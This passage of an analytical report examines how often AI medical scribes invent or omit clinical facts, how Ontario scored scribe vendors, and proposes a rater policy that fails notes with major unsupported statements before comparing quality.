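It would probably be better to ask separately whether the source supports a statement and how much harm the statement could do if wrong. Both of Fox's instructions combine these questions. "Alert, in no acute distress" and an invented aspirin allergy would both fail the first question, but only the allergy would lower the note's score much on the second. Reviewers could then argue about severity without having to agree that an unsupported statement was supported.

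### Rates per sentence and per note

Published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research. The rates vary partly because studies use different definitions, as *Beyond human ears* notes in a review of scribes' risks, and partly because they use different denominators.

| Audit | What it counts | Rate |
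|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences of the note with invented content | 1.47% |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Invented claims, under two definitions | 9.1% or 35.2% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with invented content | 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with an upheld error of any kind | 31.3% |

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure. Fox and colleagues describe it as vendor-linked work in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of notes written by language models. According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the invented content was significant. The study counts an error as major if it could affect diagnosis or management, and by that standard about one sentence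 in 150 contained a major invention.

If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention, the share of notes affected depends on how long the notes are and how the inventions cluster. If each note has 30 sentences and inventions fall at random, 36% of notes contain at least one, and 18% contain a major one. If inventions come in clusters of five, only about 9% of notes contain any. A company can also choose the unit that suits it, and could report that 98.5% of sentences contained no invention even if a third of the notes contained one.

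*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital study, used the same major/minor distinction and classed 10 of 19 inventions as major, including five of the six outright fabrications. The numbers are small, but they fit the concern that wholly made-up content is more likely to be dangerous.

### What doctors found in their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They reported invented content in 11.5% of the assessed drafts. Another 9.3% included something that came up in the visit but was recorded wrongly or misattributed, such as a spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's list.

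The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They found an error rated 4 or 5 in 5.3% of notes. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician hadn't proposed, and another included a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

Unlike outside raters, these physicians knew the patient and the visit. But they had volunteered to try the software early, and they assessed the drafts a median of four hours after the visit, apparently from memory. If a scribe invents a normal finding that the physician usually records, the physician may wrongly remember having checked it. The figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

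The form's wording also lowered the count. Physicians had to report whether the draft contained "inaccurate, undiscussed, hallucinated information that was made up by the AI". A physician whose patient had clear lungs could answer no even if the AI had invented the chest examination, because the finding was accurate.

### How common omissions are

Taylor's physicians reported omissions in 18% of drafts, more often than any other error. The form's question about omissions was much broader, covering anything the physician would have included but the draft left out. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The figures are close, but the methods differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

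Omission figures are higher in audits that report them as a share of all errors. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five scribes and graded the notes against a list of key facts for each case. Omissions made up 76% of the errors. Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, tested two products and found shares of 83% and 54%. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products made omissions, although the researchers rated every product's notes good or excellent.

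Fox's share was only 23%, mainly because of the reviewing rule. Omissions were the most common specific kind of error proposed in the first stage, but the hostile reviewers upheld just 6% of them. In a check of 40 omissions they rejected, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Such omissions may still matter to some readers. For example, a doctor who checks only the allergy list could miss an allergy mentioned in the history.

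Auditors tend to find omissions when they start from a list of expected facts, and inventions when they start from the note's own sentences. Automated reviewers have particular trouble with omissions, which they detect little better than chance, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

In some audits, omissions are a minority of the errors. The Japanese study found one omission and 19 inventions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could see the medicine boxes as well as hear the patient got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and 10 of those errors were omissions.

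Comparing the percentages can understate how much more common omissions are than inventions, because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and inventions per note sentence. Asgari and colleagues found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, a little over twice the rate of inventions in note sentences, but a transcript is much longer than a note. With 100 sentences in the transcript and 30 in the note, the rates would mean 3.5 omissions for every 0.4 inventions, or about eight to one.

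Omissions were 50% more common than inventions, but inventions were more often serious. Taylor's physicians gave a severity of 4 or 5 to 22% of the inventions they found and 11% of the omissions. Serious inventions appeared in nine drafts and serious omissions in seven.

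## Writing a reference policy that penalises invented critical information

When Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, chose which AI scribes to approve for doctors, it scored bidders out of 530 points, with 20 for the accuracy of the notes. Bidders had to score 371 points overall, but there was no minimum for any single criterion, so a bidder could score zero for accuracy and still pass, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

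Presence in Ontario was the largest criterion, worth 159 points. A bidder with no presence there needed full marks on everything else to pass, while one that scored zero for accuracy could lose another 139 points and still pass. The 20 approved bidders averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and the audit doesn't report that any of them scored zero.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 approved products invented content, including referrals for therapy and blood tests. One note included "no masses found", although nobody had discussed masses. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

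These are counts of products, so they don't show how often any one product makes such errors. They may also make the products look better than they are. The companies made the notes in their own time, and although they had to declare that the notes were unedited, they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), replied that the tests covered products from 2024 and that newer ones are better. He also said that scribes probably still invent content and that every serious deployment relies on doctors to review the notes. The responsible minister replied that the errors arose in testing and not in real appointments, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. Both replies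 are fair, but neither justifies the scoring rule, which could pass an inaccurate product in any year. In June 2025, Supply Ontario told clinicians in its *News and Updates* (2025) that the approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions".

### A higher weight or a minimum score

The Auditor General recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and set minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but declined to increase the weights, saying that the existing weights were appropriate.

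The second proposal would do more. The pass mark was 70% of the total, so a zero on one criterion guarantees failure only if that criterion carries more than 30% of the points. Even if Supply Ontario had quadrupled the weight of accuracy to 80 points, a bidder who scored zero on it could still have passed. A minimum accuracy score of 14 out of 20 would have excluded that bidder. But Supply Ontario promised minimum scores "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized" and didn't mention accuracy, so it may not have closed this gap.

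A minimum score of this kind is a gate, a criterion that a product or note must pass before anything else counts. People who compare notes for training need the same gate, because good organisation in a model's note can also offset an invented finding.

### What developers have told their raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers for training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), when aims conflicted, the raters put helpfulness first in ranking answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". OpenAI explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which it left to future work.

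OpenAI was mainly thinking of conflicts in which a user asks for something harmful. With clinical notes, the same split would mean training a scribe on votes for the fuller note B and then marking it down for the invented chest examination. InstructGPT's raters also marked whether each answer contained a hallucination, but they could still rank a flagged answer first, and the reward model learned only from the rankings.

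OpenAI wrote a clearer instruction for a separate test of toxic language. If both outputs were plausible, raters were to rank the less toxic one higher, even if the other was slightly more plausible. A policy for clinical notes needs a similar rule that specifies when avoiding invented facts takes priority over other considerations.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical answers, uses written criteria instead of a general ranking. The Decoder reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 scenarios with about 48,000 criteria, which the language model GPT-4.1 applies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or unsafe content. A later version, summarised in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, also covers clinical documentation and deducts points for very long answers. At least three physicians write and revise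 the criteria for each of its examples.

Negative points are better than a scale whose lowest accuracy mark is 1 out of 5. But HealthBench still adds up the points, so an answer that loses ten for a dangerous statement can regain them by meeting two five-point criteria, one for a clear plan and one for a good history.

Some rubrics for clinical notes have no negative points. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that 20 clinicians wrote for 823 consultations to test a scribe made by Canvas Medical, where several of the researchers work. Every criterion begins "Reward for" and has a positive weight. Each rubric had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating what the chart already contains. Criteria for accuracy and safety were optional.

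Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if it matched the preference of the clinician who wrote it. The clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes. A language model then scored both notes three times with the rubric, and the best note's lowest score had to exceed the worst note's highest. If a clinician overlooked the invented examination and picked B over A, a rubric with "Reward for recording examination findings" could pass this test, while one that scored A higher would fail.

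*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has more useful rules for a program that generates criteria. Each criterion must have a yes or no answer and name the actual value, such as a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, instead of just "mentions the creatinine value". For decisions that affect safety, one criterion must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. For a note about a telephone call, the equivalent would be "The note reports no findings from a physical examination".

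The most detailed public rules for clinical notes are in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, which the scribe company Abridge published in August 2025. Raters judge separately how well the transcript supports a statement and how much harm the statement could do. The five levels of support run from "directly supported" through reasonable and questionable inferences to "unmentioned" and "contradiction". Severity is rated major, moderate or minimal. Abridge's rules classify single statements, so a policy for comparing notes has to add a rule for which note raters should prefer when one is safer and the other reads better.

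### The source and the supporting line

The clauses below are a draft for raters who compare two notes of the same consultation. They draw on these documents and on the audits of AI scribes, but nobody has tested them together.

> *Source.* Judge each note against the recording, its transcript and any part of the patient's record that the scribe could see. If the recording and transcript differ, follow the recording. An earlier record can support the patient's history but not a finding from this consultation.

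Raters need to know what the scribe could see. For example, the patient's age in the note from *Beyond Literal Summarization* may be faithful if the scribe could see his chart, but it is invented if the scribe had only the conversation.

The last sentence of the clause covers examination findings copied from earlier visits. A chart entry from a visit in March that the man's chest was clear doesn't support writing "chest clear" in a note of today's telephone call.

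> *Supporting line.* For every critical statement in a note, copy the source line that supports it. If a later line changes the meaning, copy that one. The line must show whether something happened or was only planned. If no line supports the statement, write "none".

An example from Abridge shows why the later line matters. A patient says he has taken Prozac for about two years, then corrects himself and says it was Lexapro. A rater who searched for "Prozac" and stopped at the first match would approve the wrong drug. Under the same clause, a rater would also catch the electrocardiogram that a scribe recorded as done when no one had yet arranged it.

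Note B of the cough call has about seven critical statements: no blood, no chest pain, mild breathlessness, a clear chest, a probable viral infection, paracetamol and advice on when to return. In a short transcript, a rater could find lines supporting six of them fairly quickly. When checking the clear chest, the rater would instead find the doctor saying that she can't examine him.

A checking program could save raters time by first flagging lines that may be unsupported. Abridge says its program caught 97% of unsupported statements in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. No outsider has checked those figures, and Abridge doesn't report how many supported statements its program flagged by mistake. Raters would still need to open the source wherever the program found support, because otherwise they would miss the same errors it missed.

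### Critical statements

> *Critical classes.* Find a supporting line for every statement in the classes below, even if it seems routine.

| Class | An error to catch |
|---|---|
| Allergies and reactions | An aspirin allergy, when the patient's answer was inaudible |
| Drugs, doses and changes to treatment | A blood-pressure drug in place of ibuprofen |
| Examination findings and vital signs, including normal ones | "No masses found", when nobody discussed masses |
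| Tests and procedures | Blood tests that nobody ordered |
| Diagnoses, and how certain they are | Anxiety, when nobody mentioned it |
| Symptoms that affect urgency, whether present or absent | "Denies chest pain", when the patient reported it |
| Referrals, follow-up and advice on when to return | A referral for therapy that nobody proposed |
| The person a statement describes | A spouse's medication in the patient's list |

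All these examples come from Abridge's rules, the Ontario tests or the audits of AI scribes. A list like this is easier to apply than a general question about harm. OpenAI originally asked its raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but switched to more specific questions because the original question required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

The list names normal findings because raters are likely to skip them. An invented lump would prompt a doctor to examine the patient again and probably discover the error at the next appointment. An invented "no masses found" suggests that nobody needs to re-examine the patient, which could delay a diagnosis for months.

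### Permitted inferences

> *Inference.* A note may restate the source in medical language, but it must not add an event, a measurement or a decision, or make a diagnosis sound more certain than it does in the source. It must not report a finding from an examination that never happened, even in cautious wording.

| In the source | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some nausea, no vomiting | "Nausea without emesis" | Allowed, because emesis means vomiting |
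| Gets breathless climbing stairs | "Dyspnea on exertion" | Allowed, because it means the same |
| Doctor tests for a bacterium that can cause ulcers | "Possible peptic ulcer" | Allowed, because it keeps the doubt |
| Same | "Peptic ulcer disease" | Not allowed, because it removes the doubt |
| Patient continues metformin and the clinic monitors blood sugar | "Diabetes" | Not allowed without further support |
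| Doctor plans follow-up in four weeks | "Consider specialist referral if symptoms persist" | Not allowed, because it adds a decision |
| Doctor can't examine the patient | "Chest likely clear" | Not allowed, because it adds a finding |

Abridge would allow the diabetes example. It considers an inference reasonable if most clinicians would feel confident drawing it from the transcript alone, and it illustrates this with a very similar case. But doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome, and a wrong diagnosis of diabetes can stay in a record for years. Writing "takes metformin" gives the next doctor nearly as much information without guessing. If the chart lists diabetes and the scribe could see the chart, the diagnosis has a supporting line.

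Published evaluators disagree about the referral example. *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts a referral to a stomach specialist that the doctor never mentioned, because guidelines recommend one if treatment fails. It also accepts an order for a blood-sugar test when the patient has classic symptoms of diabetes. Ontario's evaluators treated unmentioned referrals and blood tests as inventions. The safety rule in *Beyond Literal Summarization* itself seems to support them, since it requires the paper's checker to reject any "procedure or test not mentioned".

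Ontario's evaluators have the better rule for a clinical note. Even a sensible suggestion doesn't record what the doctor decided, and a colleague who reads it in the note may assume that the doctor considered a referral and the patient agreed. A scribe could offer such suggestions outside the note, where nobody would mistake them for part of the consultation.

However, the clause must allow ordinary medical language, so raters should follow two other rules from *Beyond Literal Summarization*: equivalent drug names always match, and any part of the consultation can support a statement. For example, a plan to avoid penicillin is supported if the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy while describing his history.

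### Severity and omissions

> *Severity.* An error is major if, left uncorrected, it has a real chance of causing substantial harm. It is moderate if it could affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm, and minor if it would make little or no difference. An unsupported critical statement counts as major unless you can explain why it is less serious.

The levels simplify Abridge's. Abridge asks raters what "most clinicians would agree" on, which a rater working alone has to imagine. Here, the rater starts at major and must give a reason to go lower. This gives the rater a firmer basis for the decision, and a later reviewer can check the reason.

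A rater could lower "alert, in no acute distress" to minor if no decision depended on it, but "chest clear on auscultation" would stay major in the cough case because it could delay a real examination.

Severity depends on the possible harm, regardless of whether the source contradicts the statement or doesn't mention it. Abridge treats subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, as especially serious because they are easy to miss. That makes sense for a draft that a doctor will review, since the doctor will probably delete an obvious error.

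> *Omissions.* Before reading the notes, list the critical facts in the source. Then check both notes against the list and grade each missing fact on the same three levels. "Not examined", "not asked" and "inaudible" count as complete entries when they are true.

Without this clause, a note that read only "Telephone call about a cough" would beat note B. The one-line note would fail under the clause because it leaves out the breathlessness, the assessment and the advice on when to return.

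The rater makes the list first because a fluent note can seem complete even when facts are missing. Someone who reads a tidy account of a patient's back pain may not notice that it leaves out what he said about feeling suicidal. Ontario's evaluators found that missing mental health details were the most widespread fault in the approved products, ahead of wrong drugs and invented content.

Under the final sentence of the clause, note A's "No examination possible" gets full credit.

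### The gate and the possible answers

> A note fails if it has a major unsupported statement or a major omission. A note that passes ranks above one that fails, whatever their other scores. If both pass, raters compare them on thoroughness, organisation, clarity and usefulness, and deduct points for moderate and minor errors.

"Unsupported" includes facts that the note records wrongly. A scribe that replaces one drug with another has both omitted the correct drug and added an unsupported one, and the rater shouldn't need to classify the error before failing the note.

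> *Answers.* Choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie", "both unacceptable" or "cannot verify". Choose "tie" only if both notes pass. Choose "cannot verify" only if the scribe could see a source that you can't, and name that source.

Developers should treat each answer differently in the training data. A preference becomes an ordinary comparison. A tie means two acceptable notes are about equally good, so a developer can count it as half a win for each or leave it out. OpenAI encouraged ties when it collected rankings for InstructGPT but dropped them before training the reward model.

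The developer shouldn't record a "both unacceptable" rating as a tie, because a Bradley–Terry model would learn only that the two notes deserve equal scores, which could both be high. The developer can instead keep the failures as separate pass/fail labels and use them to train a second model, which also needs the transcript, to screen notes before the reward model ranks them.

"Cannot verify" needs a narrow definition because a tired rater can choose it to avoid a harder judgement. Suppose the recording is muffled where the doctor gives a dose, and the note lists 20 mg. If the scribe had only the same recording, it had no basis for the number, and the rater should mark the dose unsupported. If the scribe could also see a prescription that the rater can't open, the rater can't verify the dose, and the developer should supply the prescription or leave the comparison out.

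### Scoring the cough notes

Suppose a rater scores the three notes on the cough call from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. The rater notices the invented examination in note B but regards it as one bad line in an otherwise accurate note, and gives the note 3 for accuracy. The scores and the notes are made up.

| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Thoroughness | 3 | 5 | 4 |
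| Organisation | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Gate | Pass | Fail | Pass |

On the plain total, B beats A by 22 to 18 and ties with C. If accuracy counts w times as much as each other criterion, A's total is 5w + 13 and B's is 3w + 19. A wins only if

$$5w + 13 > 3w + 19, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 3$$

so accuracy would need more than triple weight. A weight that works for this pair may also fail on the next. If A had scored one point less for thoroughness and one less for clarity, accuracy would need more than four times the weight.

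The gate reverses the result without any weights. B fails because it has a major unsupported statement, so A and C both beat it. A and C both pass, so the rater compares their other qualities and picks C, the fuller note. A scribe trained on these three results would learn to write a complete note without the invented finding, which is what the developer wants.

A gate has the same effect as a very large deduction. Totals on this scale run from 5 to 25, so deducting more than 20 points from any note that fails would always put it below a note that passes. A ten-point deduction, the largest that HealthBench allows for one criterion, would be enough here because B would fall to 12. It wouldn't be enough if the note with the invented information led by more than ten points on everything else.

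Neither the gate nor a heavier weight for accuracy helps if the rater misses the invention. B would then score 5 for accuracy, pass the gate and beat A by 24 to 18. Extra weight wouldn't change that gap, because both notes would have full marks for accuracy. For raters who already take errors seriously, a gate lowers the break-even detection rate as little as reversing contradictory votes does. Requiring raters to copy a supporting line therefore matters more than the gate, provided that it makes them look for one.

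### What a gate costs

A single disputed statement can decide the whole comparison under a gate, whereas under a weighted sum it changes a note's total by one point. Raters applying a gate will sometimes fail good notes, and the risk grows with every statement they check.

Suppose a faithful note has 15 critical statements, and a rater wrongly finds a major fault in each with a probability of 2%. The chance that the note fails is

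$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%$$

With five critical statements, it would be about 10%. Even a careful rater would therefore push training towards shorter notes, because each extra statement is another chance to fail. The omissions clause counteracts this only for facts important enough to be on the rater's list.

To reduce these false alarms, whenever a rater fails a note, a second rater could compare the flagged statement with the full source and decide whether the failure is justified. If the second rater rejects four out of five false alarms, the share of faithful 15-statement notes that fail drops from 26% to about 6%. If the second rater also confirms nine out of ten real inventions, a first-stage detection rate of 60% falls only to 54%. Requiring two raters to find each invention independently would lower it to 36%.

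The second check won't settle disagreements about severity. Note A leaves out the doctor's advice to come in if the man is still coughing in a week. One clinician may consider this a moderate omission, because "Come in if worse" covers the most urgent cases. Another may consider it major, because a lingering cough in an ex-smoker can be a sign of lung cancer. If the omission is moderate, A passes and beats B. If it is major, both notes are unacceptable and the pair gives the reward model no preference to train on.

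How strictly raters review the notes also determines how many preferences depend on the gate alone. If 31% of notes fail, and failures are independent, one note passes and the other fails in about 43% of pairs, so the gate alone settles those preferences. Both notes fail in another 10% of pairs, and this share grows as raters become stricter.

These drawbacks are a reason to reserve the gate for errors that raters can settle by looking at the source. Raters can check the source to see whether anyone examined the man's chest, but it often can't settle whether a clinical conclusion is sound. For debatable claims, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* recommends criteria that check the reasoning instead of requiring one particular conclusion. Similarly, a developer could let a disputed severity grade lower a note's score without failing the note, at least until a senior clinician has ruled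 on that kind of case.

The record of each failure should also include the statement or omission that caused it, the supporting line or its absence, and the severity. If a clinic later decides that missing follow-up advice is always major, the developer can find the affected comparisons and change their results without asking raters to judge every note again.

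## Tests of rubrics: do they raise agreement and reduce invented facts?

Nobody has tested the draft policy as a whole, but researchers have tested versions of most of its parts. They usually measure agreement between raters first. Agreement is easy to measure but can mislead, because two raters can agree perfectly when both have overlooked an invented chest examination.

### One score for a whole note

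PDQI-9 has a mixed record on agreement. In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) had raters score emergency department notes, some written by human scribes. Some raters typically gave lower scores than others, and the scale didn't distinguish good notes from poor ones. In Fox and colleagues' account of the study, each of 220 notes received scores from two raters, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.07, so one rater's score explained about half a percent of the variation in the other's.

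The Veterans Affairs study, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, cites earlier research that found the scale valid and highly reliable. But the study's researchers dropped the item on usefulness because they couldn't decide what made a note "extremely relevant".

Raters have similar trouble with AI notes. Suki's *One score nine dimensions zero signal* reports that its PDQI-9 raters couldn't agree on what counted as a hallucination, and even their accuracy scores were unreliable. If the raters in Suki's 97-visit comparison had the same difficulty, its rates of invented content are less certain than they look.

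### Checking one sentence at a time

Raters might agree more if they judged smaller pieces of text. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* with 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one each by physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with three physicians rating each answer. They judged whether the answer was correct, was relevant to the question, and told the patient about risks.

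The table gives the raters' agreement as Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected if raters picked options at random with equal probability. The sentence column has two figures because the researchers combined the ratings in two ways. In one of them, a single incorrect sentence makes the whole answer incorrect.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
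|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Telling the patient about risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness for each sentence and relevance for the whole answer. This fits the draft policy, in which raters check each statement and then compare whole notes for usefulness.

The gain in agreement on correctness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians found so few errors. In the sentence-by-sentence ratings, GPT-4's answers averaged 0.98 for correctness, Llama's 0.93 and the physicians' 0.99. If those averages are the shares of answers marked correct, raters who marked answers wrong at random at the same rates would agree about 94% of the time, a kappa of 0.87. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the physicians found the same errors.

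The effect on short answers is more persuasive. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. When raters judged whole answers, they scored the physicians 0.78 for correctness and both models above 0.9. When they judged single sentences, the physicians' score rose to 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had confused length with information. Judging single sentences seems to have stopped raters from marking an answer down for being brief, which would help the shorter note A against the fuller note B.

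Rating individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Raters judged six sentences from each answer, but rating only three gave similar averages in about half the time. Three are enough for a developer to estimate a system's average quality, but not for screening individual notes, because a rater who checks three random sentences of a ten-sentence note will miss a single invented finding 70% of the time. Checking only the critical classes saves time with less risk.

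### Giving raters a list of facts

Physicians agreed least about risks, probably because they had to decide what an answer should have mentioned. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, made such judgements easier by having one clinician listen to the recording, list every fact and mark each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Other clinicians then checked notes against the list without hearing the recording.

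Three clinicians used lists of facts for 20 real consultations to check notes by an early language model. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), was 0.74 on whether each listed fact appeared in the note and 0.67 on whether each item in the note was correct. An earlier study had given raters only the recording. The two studies can be compared only on error counts. Agreement on the number of missing facts was 0.97 with the lists and 0.37 without them, and agreement on the number of incorrect items was 0.73 with the lists and 0.54 without them. The studies used different consultations and raters, so the lists may not account for the whole difference.

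Some of this agreement comes from all three raters relying on the same clinician's list. If the list leaves out a fact or gets it wrong, all three will make the same mistake. In a pilot, two clinicians each wrote lists for the same ten consultations. About 94% of the first clinician's items appeared on the second's lists, but only 78% of the second's appeared on the first's. Raters who follow the draft policy also have the transcript and can catch errors in the list.

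Writing a full list for a ten-minute consultation took about an hour, and the lists averaged 56 items. A developer can reuse the list for every note written from that consultation, and a list of only the critical facts would be shorter.

Savkov's clinicians agreed less about importance, with an alpha of 0.52 overall and only 0.39 for one pair. More detailed written definitions may help. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the team that audited the three scribes had two language models grade how serious it would be to omit various facts. Kappa was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one, although the second test used a different pair of models and different facts. Two clinicians also graded 32 items with the rubric. They matched its existing grades on 25 and were never more than one grade away, though one grade can still decide whether a note passes a gate.

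### Agreement between automated graders and physicians

Few developers can pay clinicians to check every note, so many use a language model to apply the rubric. HealthBench's automated grader is the best-studied example. Researchers compare its verdicts on each criterion with physicians' verdicts using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro F1 gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

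In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with each other, depending on the theme. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, and their overall scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. In a small check on the English version, automated graders scored about 0.67 for agreement with physicians, who scored 0.73 with each other.

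Physicians disagreed on about 22.5% of HealthBench cases, even though its criteria are specific and written down. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* attributes only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement to differences in rubric design. Disagreement was more common where a better-written question could have removed the uncertainty, but this also explained little of the variation, so better wording alone probably won't make clinicians agree.

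None of these comparisons shows how many errors the grader misses, because agreement also rises when physicians and the model both accept a plausible but false statement.

### Checklists from doctors' complaints

In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), most of them from Abridge, built a rubric from doctors' feedback on a scribe's notes. The feedback consisted of written comments and star ratings from about 22,000 consultations. A language model turned roughly 7,700 comments on the assessment and plan, the part of the note with the diagnosis and treatment, into 97 yes/no questions. The team merged duplicates and removed questions that didn't apply to every visit. To test whether a model could apply the rest, they had another model rewrite good notes so that they should fail a question, then checked whether the evaluating model detected the failure.

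The final checklist has 25 questions, and a note's score is the share it passes. Ten candidate questions failed the test, including one on whether the note avoided "unnecessary and speculative language". That might have been one of the most useful questions for checking a scribe that records a suspected ulcer as confirmed.

Zhou and colleagues compared the checklist with ten questions that a model wrote without seeing any comments. In 109 pairs of notes, the notes that the company's clinical experts preferred scored significantly higher on the checklist but not on the ten questions. This shows that the checklist reflects the experts' preferences, including any preference for fluent notes with invented facts.

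Another test used the questions that each doctor's comment addressed to predict whether the doctor had given one star or five. Predictions based on the checklist were right 70% of the time, and those based on the ten questions were right 62% of the time. But 62% of the ratings were one star, so always guessing one star would have done as well as the ten questions. The test also used doctors' comments, not the notes themselves, so it doesn't show that the checklist can be used to identify a bad note.

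When the researchers damaged good notes, for example by deleting sentences or inserting irrelevant ones, the checklist's score fell by 2.30 on average and the shorter list's by 0.91. The paper doesn't give a clear unit. If the figures count failed questions, the damage made notes fail about 9% of the questions on each list, and the checklist's score fell further only because it has more questions. If the figures are percentage points, both drops were small.

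The checklist also depends on doctors' comments, so Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may have no question about a problem nobody complains about. A doctor who doesn't notice an invented "chest clear on auscultation" won't complain about it, so the rubric can miss the same invented facts that preference ratings miss. Every question also carries equal weight, so an invented referral that fails one question lowers the score by only 4 points out of 100. Physicians had not yet tested the checklist on notes in use.

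### What automated judges miss

Models do better when they check a statement against a record. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Chung and colleagues (2026) in which an AI checker was given the patient's record, and its best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in summaries of hospital stays. How good that result is depends on how many statements were unsupported. If 90% were supported, a checker that accepted every statement would agree with clinicians on 90% of them.

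Checking a note's statements one by one can't reveal what the note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested automated judges on both omissions and false statements. Its researchers corrected notes against the transcripts, then made 500 flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. A GPT model judged the notes under eight designs, which varied the instruction, the type of answer and the number of attempts.

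When the flawed copy had an added or altered fact, the judges rated it below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it had an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. In practice, a judge has no clean copy to compare against. The design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes. Two designs that asked whether the note was complete, yes or no, flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete notes.

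A Gemini model showed the same imbalance, although one of its designs caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms. The researchers attribute the imbalance to omissions leaving no text for the judge to examine. More votes and better wording changed how often the judges raised an alarm, but hardly improved their ability to tell the notes apart.

Listing the facts first helped, as it had for Savkov's clinicians. The researchers tested two methods in which a model extracted the facts from the transcript and looked for each one in the note. A multi-step program caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single longer prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared in another. Even the longer prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, so a developer can't rely on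 it alone to enforce the omissions clause.

The judges weren't reliable at detecting false statements either. On a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, the best design caught 51% of the faulty texts at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the correct ones. The judges had no transcript to check these texts against, and might do better with one.

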